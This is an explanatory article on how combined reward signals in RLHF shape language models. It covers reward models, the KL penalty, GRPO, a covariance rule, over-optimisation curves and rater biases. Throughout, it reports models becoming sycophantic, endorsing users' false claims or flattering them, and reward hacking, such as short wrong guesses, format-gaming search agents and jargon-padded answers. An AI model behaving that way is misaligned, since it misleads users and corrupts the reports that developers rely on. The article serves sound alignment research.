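# Combining reward signals in RLHF: what each added signal improves and what it distorts

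## How reward signals train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models that can already produce fluent text. The model writes answers, developers score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any source of these scores is a reward signal, and each one misses something. For example, a program that checks the final number in a maths answer doesn't assess the quality of the explanation. Developers therefore keep adding signals, but the additions have side effects. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a withdrawn GPT-4o update that flattered users, says the company is always experimenting with new signals, "but each one has its quirks".

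### From pretrained model to policy

Developers start with a pretrained model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). It can continue almost any passage, but it has not yet been trained to answer questions helpfully. The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or existing models, and train the model to reproduce the answers.

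Next, in reinforcement learning, the model receives a prompt and writes one or more answers, which the reward signals score. A training algorithm then changes the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones become less probable. The updated model writes the next batch of answers. Researchers call the model in this loop the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Before training, a policy might give a blunt correction a 30% chance and a soft one 70%, and training changes these probabilities. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* that a fault in the scoring carries over into later rounds, since each update also changes what the policy writes next.

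*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early and much-copied case. About 40 contractors supplied the human input. The training used some 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning, 33,000 for rankings of model answers, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning prompts had no human labels, so a second model, trained on the rankings, scored the answers.

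Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the loop and trains directly on a fixed collection of preferred and rejected answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, keeps the loop so that the reward acts on answers the policy itself writes. However, reinforcement learning reshapes attempts that a model already makes and, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses, cannot reinforce an attempt that never occurs.

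### How comparisons become a score

Raters in these pipelines mostly compare answers. Training needs a number for each answer, and a reward model bridges the gap: it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, and developers fit it so that its scores predict which answer a rater would choose. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y$ and $y'$, with reward model $r$,

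$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The formula converts the difference of 1 into a 0.73 probability that a rater prefers A. Fitting the reward model means minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. When the rater picks B, fitting pulls the two scores towards each other or reverses them.

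The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. For InstructGPT, the developers shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. *Rufus-Air* describes the scores as unbounded and noisy, and warns that a higher score does not always go with a better answer.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. When the researchers split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, the models predicted that group's choices 69.6% of the time. That accuracy is respectable given how much the contractors disagreed, but the models were still wrong on about three comparisons in ten.

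A reward model's score is a measurable proxy for what the developer wants, and sometimes the developer knows from the start that the two differ. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, so the policy was trained on that priority. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, the researchers said, those were what they really cared about.

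### How hard to push

If a proxy is imperfect, it matters how far training chases it. The standard precaution is to reward the policy for its score and charge it for moving away from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for each prompt as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

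Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is its starting point, usually the fine-tuned model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that starting point. It is the average, over answers sampled from $\pi$, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure. A larger $\beta$ gives the penalty less weight, so the policy moves further towards high reward.

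This problem has an exact solution, at least for an idealised policy that can take any shape:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a plain one with probability 90% and reward 0, and an elaborate one with probability 10% and reward 1. The elaborate answer's probability rises to 23% at $\beta = 1$, 69% at $\beta = 3$, and 94% at $\beta = 5$. The rewards and the quality of the answers are the same in all three cases. If the reward model slightly overrated elaborate answers, the effect would be barely noticeable at low $\beta$, but at high $\beta$ the model would produce little except elaborate answers.

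Real algorithms only approximate this formula. Notation also varies in the literature. Many texts, including the InstructGPT paper and Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put $\beta$ in front of the penalty, where a larger value means *weaker* pressure.

The KL penalty guards against over-optimisation, in which the proxy's score keeps rising while real quality falls. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a recent example from a 688-billion-parameter model. When its developers trained one capability at a time, the policy often learned to exploit that capability's reward and got worse at behaviour that the stage did not score. Even so, their final recipe used no KL penalty. Without the penalty, there is still optimisation pressure, but no single coefficient describes it. The learning rate, the number of updates and the limits on each update jointly determine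 how far the policy moves from its starting point.

### From scores to updates

A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 5 can't be interpreted by itself. The training algorithm therefore uses the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the score is than what the policy would ordinarily get on that prompt. The advantage's sign determines the direction of the update, and its size determines the strength.

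InstructGPT's training used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which estimates the ordinary level with an extra network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. It samples several answers to the same prompt and lets them serve as one another's yardstick. For answer $i$ with score $r_i$,

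$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

Say the policy writes four answers and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 2 and 5. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation 1.5, which gives these advantages:

| Answer | Score | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1.00 | less likely |
| B | 2 | −0.33 | slightly less likely |
| C | 2 | −0.33 | slightly less likely |
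| D | 5 | +1.67 | more likely |

B and C beat A and still lose ground, because all that counts is which side of the group average they fall on. Adding 100 to every score would leave the table's last two columns as they are, and so would multiplying every score by ten. (Some software divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation. D's advantage then comes to 1.44. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

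If all the answers in a group receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A.X K2 therefore discarded instruction-following prompts that were already too easy. With a pass-or-fail reward, a passing answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers pass. In a group of 16, the size used to train A.X K2, a single passing answer gets an advantage of 3.9, while eight passing answers get 1.0 each.

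GRPO in its basic form gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If answer D contained a correct calculation and an opening compliment to the user, both become more likely. Over thousands of prompts, if compliments are unrelated to the score, their likelihood will rise about as often as it falls, and the effects roughly cancel. But if they tend to appear in high-scoring answers, they will become more common, whether or not anyone intended to reward them. This assumes one score per answer; when developers sum several scores first, the normalisation can erase differences between them.

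### The signals in current use

The algorithm is indifferent to where a score comes from, and developers now draw on many sources:

- Human raters compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.
- Users react inside the product, for instance with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.
- Answer checkers are programs that compute a verifiable reward from a definite outcome, such as a matching result or a passed test.
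- Rubrics list criteria in writing, and an AI judge, which is a language model that scores answers, usually applies them.
- Safety scores penalise harmful answers and reward safe ones.
- Style rewards favour a required format or manner.
- Length terms favour shorter answers where training would otherwise encourage padding.

A.X K2's training used most of these at once. Rules checked whether answers followed explicit instructions about format and length, and an AI judge scored safety. For tool use, some tasks had a reference call to match, while answers to longer tasks had to pass a validity check before a judge assessed them. A length penalty rewarded the shorter correct answers in a group and never rewarded a wrong answer for being brief. An AI judge, not a person, also scored the part of the mixture that the developers labelled "human preference". It sorted each prompt into one of six domains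 and marked the answer for accuracy, completeness, clarity and helpfulness, with a stronger model's answer as the reference.

RLHF in the broad sense includes pipelines like that one, where human feedback is mixed with automatic rewards or reaches the policy only through another model. *Rufus-Air* uses the term more narrowly, for reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, and takes an existing open one instead of collecting new labels. By contrast, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on programmatic checks alone. This was possible because every prompt in the data had an unambiguous test of correctness, and the developers preferred it because a reward model's noise might have overwhelmed the useful signal. Most chatbot requests have no such test. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) addresses part of that gap by breaking "a good answer" into checklist items, which in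 its experiments worked better than asking a judge for one overall rating on a scale.

### Quirks and missing skills

A quirk is a behaviour that a reward signal makes more common although nobody intended to reward it. The best-known example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Not every bad answer is a quirk, and what a developer should do about a bad answer depends on whether it is one.

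Shapira and colleagues count a response as sycophantic only when the model endorses a false belief that the user's message conveys. They distinguish this from "competency failures", which occur even when the message conveys no belief. Suppose a user asks when a treaty came into force. A model that gives the wrong year however the question is phrased lacks the information, whereas one that answers a neutral question correctly but repeats a wrong year suggested by the user is sycophantic. To attribute the sycophancy to a reward signal, a developer must also compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, because it may already have been sycophantic beforehand.

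The exponential formula shows why the remedies differ. With a quirk, the good and bad answers both start with appreciable probabilities, but the reward ranks the bad one higher, so correcting the reward can reverse the outcome. With a missing skill, the good answer starts with a probability close to zero. If that probability is one in a million, $\beta r$ must be almost 14 higher for the good answer than for the others before it becomes as likely as all of them combined. An answer that rare would also seldom be sampled in training. A.X K2's reinforcement learning used about 100,000 prompts with 16 answers each, or 1.6 million answers, so it would appear only once or twice in the run. Adjusting the reward will therefore do little until demonstrations of the skill or more pretraining make the good answer more likely.

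## Predicting what a new signal will change

If the starting model already shows a behaviour at an appreciable rate, developers can estimate before training whether a new signal will make it more common. They need a sample of the starting model's answers, the signal's score for each, and a label for whether each answer shows the behaviour. The estimate follows from the exponential formula for the trained policy.

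### The covariance rule

Let $g(x,y)$ measure some behaviour in answer $y$ to prompt $x$. It could be 1 if the answer endorses a false claim and 0 if it doesn't, or the number of compliments up to some maximum. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for the idealised policy $\pi_\beta$ trained at pressure $\beta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

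The left side is the change in the average amount of the behaviour. The covariance is the average of $g \cdot e^{\beta r}$ minus the product of the averages of $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$, and it is positive when the behaviour tends to accompany high reward. The right side uses only answers from the starting model. Its denominator is always positive, so the behaviour becomes more common if the covariance is positive and less common if it is negative.

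The proof uses the fact that the trained policy reweights each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, so its average of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]$ divided by $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[e^{\beta r}]$. Subtracting the starting average and putting both terms over the same denominator leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$ under the base policy in the numerator.

For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the rule becomes

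$$\text{change in frequency} = p(1-p)\,\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

where $p$ is the starting frequency, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among answers that show the behaviour, and $m_0$ is the same average among answers that don't. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. Suppose the behaviour always adds 0.25 to the reward and $\beta = 2$. A behaviour that starts at 30% rises to 41%, but one that starts at 1% rises only to 1.6%. A model that almost never adopts a user's mistaken opinion therefore gives a biased reward little to amplify.

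When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change is approximately

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(g, r)$$

For a yes-or-no behaviour, this equals $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward between answers with the behaviour and answers without it. That difference is easy to estimate from a modest sample, but the exponential averages are harder to estimate because a few very high scores can dominate them.

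### Testing the rule on sycophancy

The theorem describes an idealised policy, so Shapira and colleagues also tested it on real models. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they sampled 128 answers, half under an instruction to support the user and half under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

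Next, the researchers split the prompts by which group of answers scored higher and applied best-of-N selection with a different language model. This method samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. A larger N selects more strongly for high reward. (The paper proves a matching covariance rule for best-of-N, in which the answer's reward percentile raised to the power N − 1 replaces $e^{\beta r}$.) As N grew, agreement with the user's error became more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others, as predicted.

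In one comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with PPO also agreed with users' errors more often than the fine-tuned model it started from. This can happen even if the reward favours correcting users on most prompts, because the overall change depends on the size of each prompt's covariance as well as its sign. A minority of prompts with large covariances can outweigh the rest.

The 30–40% figure needs some caution because an instruction to support the user changes an answer's tone as well as its content, and a reward model might score encouraging prose higher whatever it claims. The paper acknowledges that the experiment didn't control for this. The experiment also used an even split of 64 and 64, so it measured the reward gap but not how often the model would naturally agree, and the size of the shift depends on both.

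### Adding a second signal

Shapira and colleagues analyse one reward at a time, but the small-$\beta$ form extends to a mixture in one line. If the training score is a weighted sum $r = w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_k r_k$, then, because covariance is additive,

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r) = \beta\left[w_1\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r_1) + \dots + w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r_k)\right]$$

Each signal pushes a behaviour up or down by the signal's weight times its covariance with that behaviour, and the behaviour follows the total. An existing signal may be suppressing a behaviour without anyone having planned it. A new signal with the opposite covariance can cancel that effect, even if the old signal hasn't changed. OpenAI suspected that this kind of weakening contributed to the problems with the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

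An invented example shows how much the weight matters. Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers endorse a user's false claim and the other 70% correct it. The main signal scores endorsing answers 0.5 lower than correcting ones, and a new signal scores them 1.0 higher. Each signal gives the same score to every answer within a group, the two signals' weights add up to one, and $\beta = 2$.

| Weight of new signal | Combined reward gap for endorsing | Endorsement, small-β estimate | Endorsement, exact |
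|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 9.0% | 13.6% |
| 1/5 | −0.20 | 21.6% | 22.3% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1/2 | +0.25 | 40.5% | 41.4% |

The row for one fifth is the easiest to misread. Training with the new signal lowers endorsement from 30% to 22%, but training without it would have lowered endorsement to 14%. A developer who compares the trained model only with the starting model sees endorsement fall and may conclude that the new signal is harmless. To learn what a signal did, the developer has to compare models trained with and without it.

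At a weight of one third, the two signals cancel, and endorsement stays at 30% no matter how hard the developer trains. Above that weight, training harder makes things worse. With equal weights, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 4 increases endorsement from 41% to 54%.

The same arithmetic also shows that two biased signals can be better than either one alone when their errors point in opposite directions. With both signs reversed, the main signal scores endorsement 0.5 higher and the new one, perhaps a fact-checker, scores it 1.0 lower. The main signal alone raises endorsement from 30% to 54%. Adding the new signal brings it down to 39% at a weight of one fifth, 30% at one third and 21% at one half.

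Averaging several signals also shrinks random errors if they are independent, but it doesn't shrink a bias the signals share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise argues that independent deviations in preference labels average out as comparisons accumulate, while a systematic shift carries over into the reward model and then the policy, and each stage can preserve or amplify it. Five signals from similar raters may therefore offer much less protection than two from different sources.

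Combining signals would have another drawback even if every signal were accurate. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, points out that training concentrates a model on one fixed weighting of its objectives. If users differ, or the developer's priorities later change, the model has lost some of the variety it would need to suit a different weighting.

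### Qualities that no signal rewards

Leaving a signal out also has side effects, because training can reduce a quality that isn't rewarded. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed this problem in employment contracts. Their paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considers a worker who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that this would draw effort away from curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests didn't cover.

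In their model, the best bonus for a measured task gets smaller as competing tasks become harder to measure. In the extreme case, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even when the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

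That result has two conditions. The tasks must compete for the contractor's attention, because if working on one makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task helps both. The contractor must also be willing to do some decent work without a bonus. A fine-tuned language model resembles the contractor in this second respect, since its answers already have many qualities that no signal rewards. But it has no limited supply of effort to divide between tasks, so the effect on an unrewarded quality depends instead on how that quality covaries with the reward. For example, training on a correctness check makes explanations clearer if clearly explained answers tend to pass the check, and worse if they tend to fail it.

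*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies this reasoning to an AI system whose objective covers only some of the attributes that people value. A resource constraint makes the attributes compete. If the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. The paper also gives conditions under which total value must eventually fall below any given level. Loosely, changing the attributes far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall a long way.

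Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Assume also that none can drop below zero. Total value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the objective covers only revenue and engagement quality, optimisation raises each of them to 7.1 and drives the other two to zero. The objective rises from 10 to 14.1, but total value falls from 20 to 14.1. Adding a third attribute to the objective brings total value to 17.3, and adding the fourth restores it to 20.

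Every additional signal helps in this example because each one measures its attribute perfectly. In the endorsement example, the gain can disappear when a signal also rewards something else. The recommender model also overstates how much attributes compete in language models, since an answer can be both accurate and polite.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards with business contracts, which leave out whatever the parties can't observe or can't verify at reasonable cost. Rewards similarly leave out qualities that known techniques can't teach a system to recognise. The paper advises designers to plan for a lasting mismatch between the reward and what they want, rather than treat it as a mistake in writing the reward.

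Both theories suggest ways to address a gap. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for tasks that compete with it. A developer can likewise add a signal for the neglected quality or lower the weight of the signal that displaces it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that total value can't fall if the system holds omitted attributes constant. The KL penalty is a crude version of this because it discourages all movement without distinguishing the attributes that matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose revising the objective repeatedly to include whichever attributes matter most at the time.

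### How far a proxy can be trusted

The covariance rule gives a direction, but how far training can go before a proxy stops helping has to be measured. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of data points needed, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

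The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and has lost the entire gain at twice that distance. The researchers settled on this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it at $n = 60{,}000$, so it made a genuine prediction. Larger proxies reached higher peaks. So did proxies with more data, although below about 2,000 comparisons they learned almost nothing. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty worked like stopping early: it limited how far the policy moved but gave no better gold score at a given distance. The authors warned that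 this finding might depend on their training settings.

The curve turns down only if the proxy's errors favour particular kinds of answer. Random error isn't enough. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as true quality, about half of any gain in the proxy is real. Averaging two such proxies raises this to two thirds. In both cases, true quality rises less than the proxy but never declines. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a constant error is harmless, since only differences between scores matter.

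An added signal can distort training even when it is accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) simulated training on the plain sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward. At the start, half of the answers score zero, 45% are serious attempts and 5% are quick guesses. With their settings, a serious attempt scores 1.01 on average, mostly for being correct, and a guess scores 1.10, mostly for being short. Both score above zero, so serious attempts become more common at first and accuracy rises. Once the zero-scoring answers are gone, the guesses slowly replace the serious attempts.

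The same thing happened with real models. A small model trained on correctness alone used 205 tokens to correctly find the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21, while the version trained on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards gave a wrong answer in 8 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the sum scored 0.220 for solving a problem within four attempts, compared with 0.581 when brevity counted only for correct answers. *What Broke & Why* reports a similar failure in a search agent whose reward included separate points for searching, citing sources and following a format. The training score was about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

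In Li and colleagues' simulation, correct answers started out with above-average rewards, so a covariance measured before training would have looked reassuring. Shapira and colleagues' appendix shows that, at any optimisation pressure, a behaviour changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the policy at that pressure. A developer can therefore repeat the measurement on fresh answers during training and see the sign change.

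Later work has extended the 2022 curves and also limited what developers should infer from them:

- **Methods without a reward model.** *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and its relatives, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.
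- **Fresh feedback.** According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.
- **Shape.** *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis of best-of-N and similar methods in which quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. A flawed proxy doesn't guarantee a rise followed by a fall.

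*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Increasing $K$ improves quality until $K$ reaches about $\log M$. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and the developer risks over-optimising. The allowance should therefore grow only with $\log M$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, and with it the allowance, but raises the limit by only 41%.

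They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in peak quality when the labels were clean, and about 95% when random noise had flipped a third of them. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and didn't train a policy, so it is unclear how well the limit carries over to reinforcement learning.

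A small KL divergence doesn't prove that a model is safe either. Gao and colleagues had already cautioned that a tiny but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning trained with GRPO, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL was still only 0.007, though software often averages this figure over tokens, which makes the movement of whole answers look smaller than it is. Eighty-four questions is a small test, but the full run showed the decline more clearly. Of 320 questions, the trained model failed 141 that it had solved before training and solved 4 that it had failed. Its answers also became longer and gained citations and legal jargon.

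### Where the prediction fails

Under strong pressure, the signals' effects are no longer additive. Suppose two signals each give +1 to half of the endorsing answers and half of the correcting answers, and −1 to the rest. Neither signal alone would change the rate of endorsement at any $\beta$. But if the two signals always agree on endorsing answers and are unrelated on correcting ones, their average is +1 for half of the endorsing answers and only a quarter of the correcting answers. At $\beta = 2$, optimizing the average raises endorsement from 30% to 40%. Checking each signal separately would miss this, so developers also have to check the combined score.

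Rare, very high rewards can reverse a prediction. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the average reward favors one behavior but a few extreme scores favor the other. For example, suppose every correcting answer earns 1, while 99% of endorsing answers earn 0 and the remaining 1% earn 5. Correcting answers have a far higher average, and at $\beta = 0.5$ endorsement falls from 30% to 22%. But at $\beta = 2$ it rises to 93%, and nearly all of those endorsements are the answers that earn 5. These made up only 0.3% of the starting model's output, so a sample of a hundred would probably miss them. Training might also take a while to sample one, but each time it did, the update would make them more common.

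The rule also works only for behaviours that someone thought to label. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept apologising until training collapsed. Measuring the covariance between apologies and reward would have exposed the problem in advance, but few developers would have thought to check for them. Reading the highest-scoring answers in the starting sample is a partial safeguard because it can reveal patterns that nobody has named.

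## Rewards from human raters and from users

Paid raters and users can both reward qualities that no program computes, such as whether an explanation suits the person who asked for it. But people reward only what they notice, and a reward model learns whatever distinguishes the answers they liked, including features they didn't mean to reward. Researchers have already identified many of these accidental preferences in raters' comparisons, so a developer applying the covariance rule can start with those behaviours.

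### What raters' comparisons reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied which features of an answer raters prefer. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 mark how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. A simple regression on those features predicted 71.3% of raters' choices on held-out pairs, and a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

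Other things being equal, answers were more likely to win if they were truthful or matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. However, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24 under the Bradley-Terry formula. At $\beta = 5$, a gap of that size would raise the share of answers with a given feature from 30% to 59%.

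### Length and formatting

Length was the first accidental preference that researchers measured closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of preferences, then compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, which has long-form questions with human labels, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores at a given length, and the rest came from longer answers. Higher scores at a given length accounted for 27% of the gain on synthetic dialogues and 53% on technical questions.

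The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat its starting point in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for standard training. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour long answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text but won only 48%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

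When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length to remove length bias, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%. That is barely better than guessing, so length must have accounted for much of what the model had learned. The best of their other methods halved the correlation without reducing accuracy.

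Newer reward models can err in the opposite direction, by penalising long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length, penalised them and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

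In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest unchanged. They tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs of answers. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

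The models' choices matched people's most closely on lists. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had lists, and the models had learned this real human preference. Raters favored jargon only slightly, at 54.4%, yet the models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the test pairs, because the models had exaggerated a weak pattern in the data. Across the five features, the correlation between a feature and the model's choice averaged +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices on the same pairs. More careful training of the reward model can address this exaggeration, but it won't remove a preference that the raters share.

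### Agreement and confident tone

Agreement with the user is harder to judge than length because a rater needs to know whether the user is right. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Human judges also usually preferred the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

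This was a severe test because each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the judges couldn't look anything up. It was lenient in one respect, since the judges weren't the people who held the misconceptions.

Best-of-N selection with this preference model reduced two of the kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured, but reinforcement learning with it increased some kinds, including biased feedback on users' work. The model selected more truthful answers when the researchers inserted a request for truthfulness at the start of the conversation it was scoring. It therefore had some of the information needed to favour corrections, but its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect it.

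Recent reward models still sometimes favour a wrong answer because the user suggested it. Fein and colleagues tested five models, keeping only questions on which the model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. This test was cleaner than the one behind Shapira and colleagues' figure of 30–40% because it excluded questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

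The same study measured the reward models' preference for a confident tone. Prefacing a correct answer with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Among wrong answers, all five models scored the blunt version above the hedged one, even though the hedged one serves users better. Training a policy on these scores therefore rewards it for sounding certain whether or not its answer is correct.

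It is less clear how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from raters. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 open checkpoints from five model families at successive stages of training. The tendency to abandon a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models and present in every post-trained model. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. But post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so these results don't establish that preference comparisons alone cause the sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

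### Correcting a reward model

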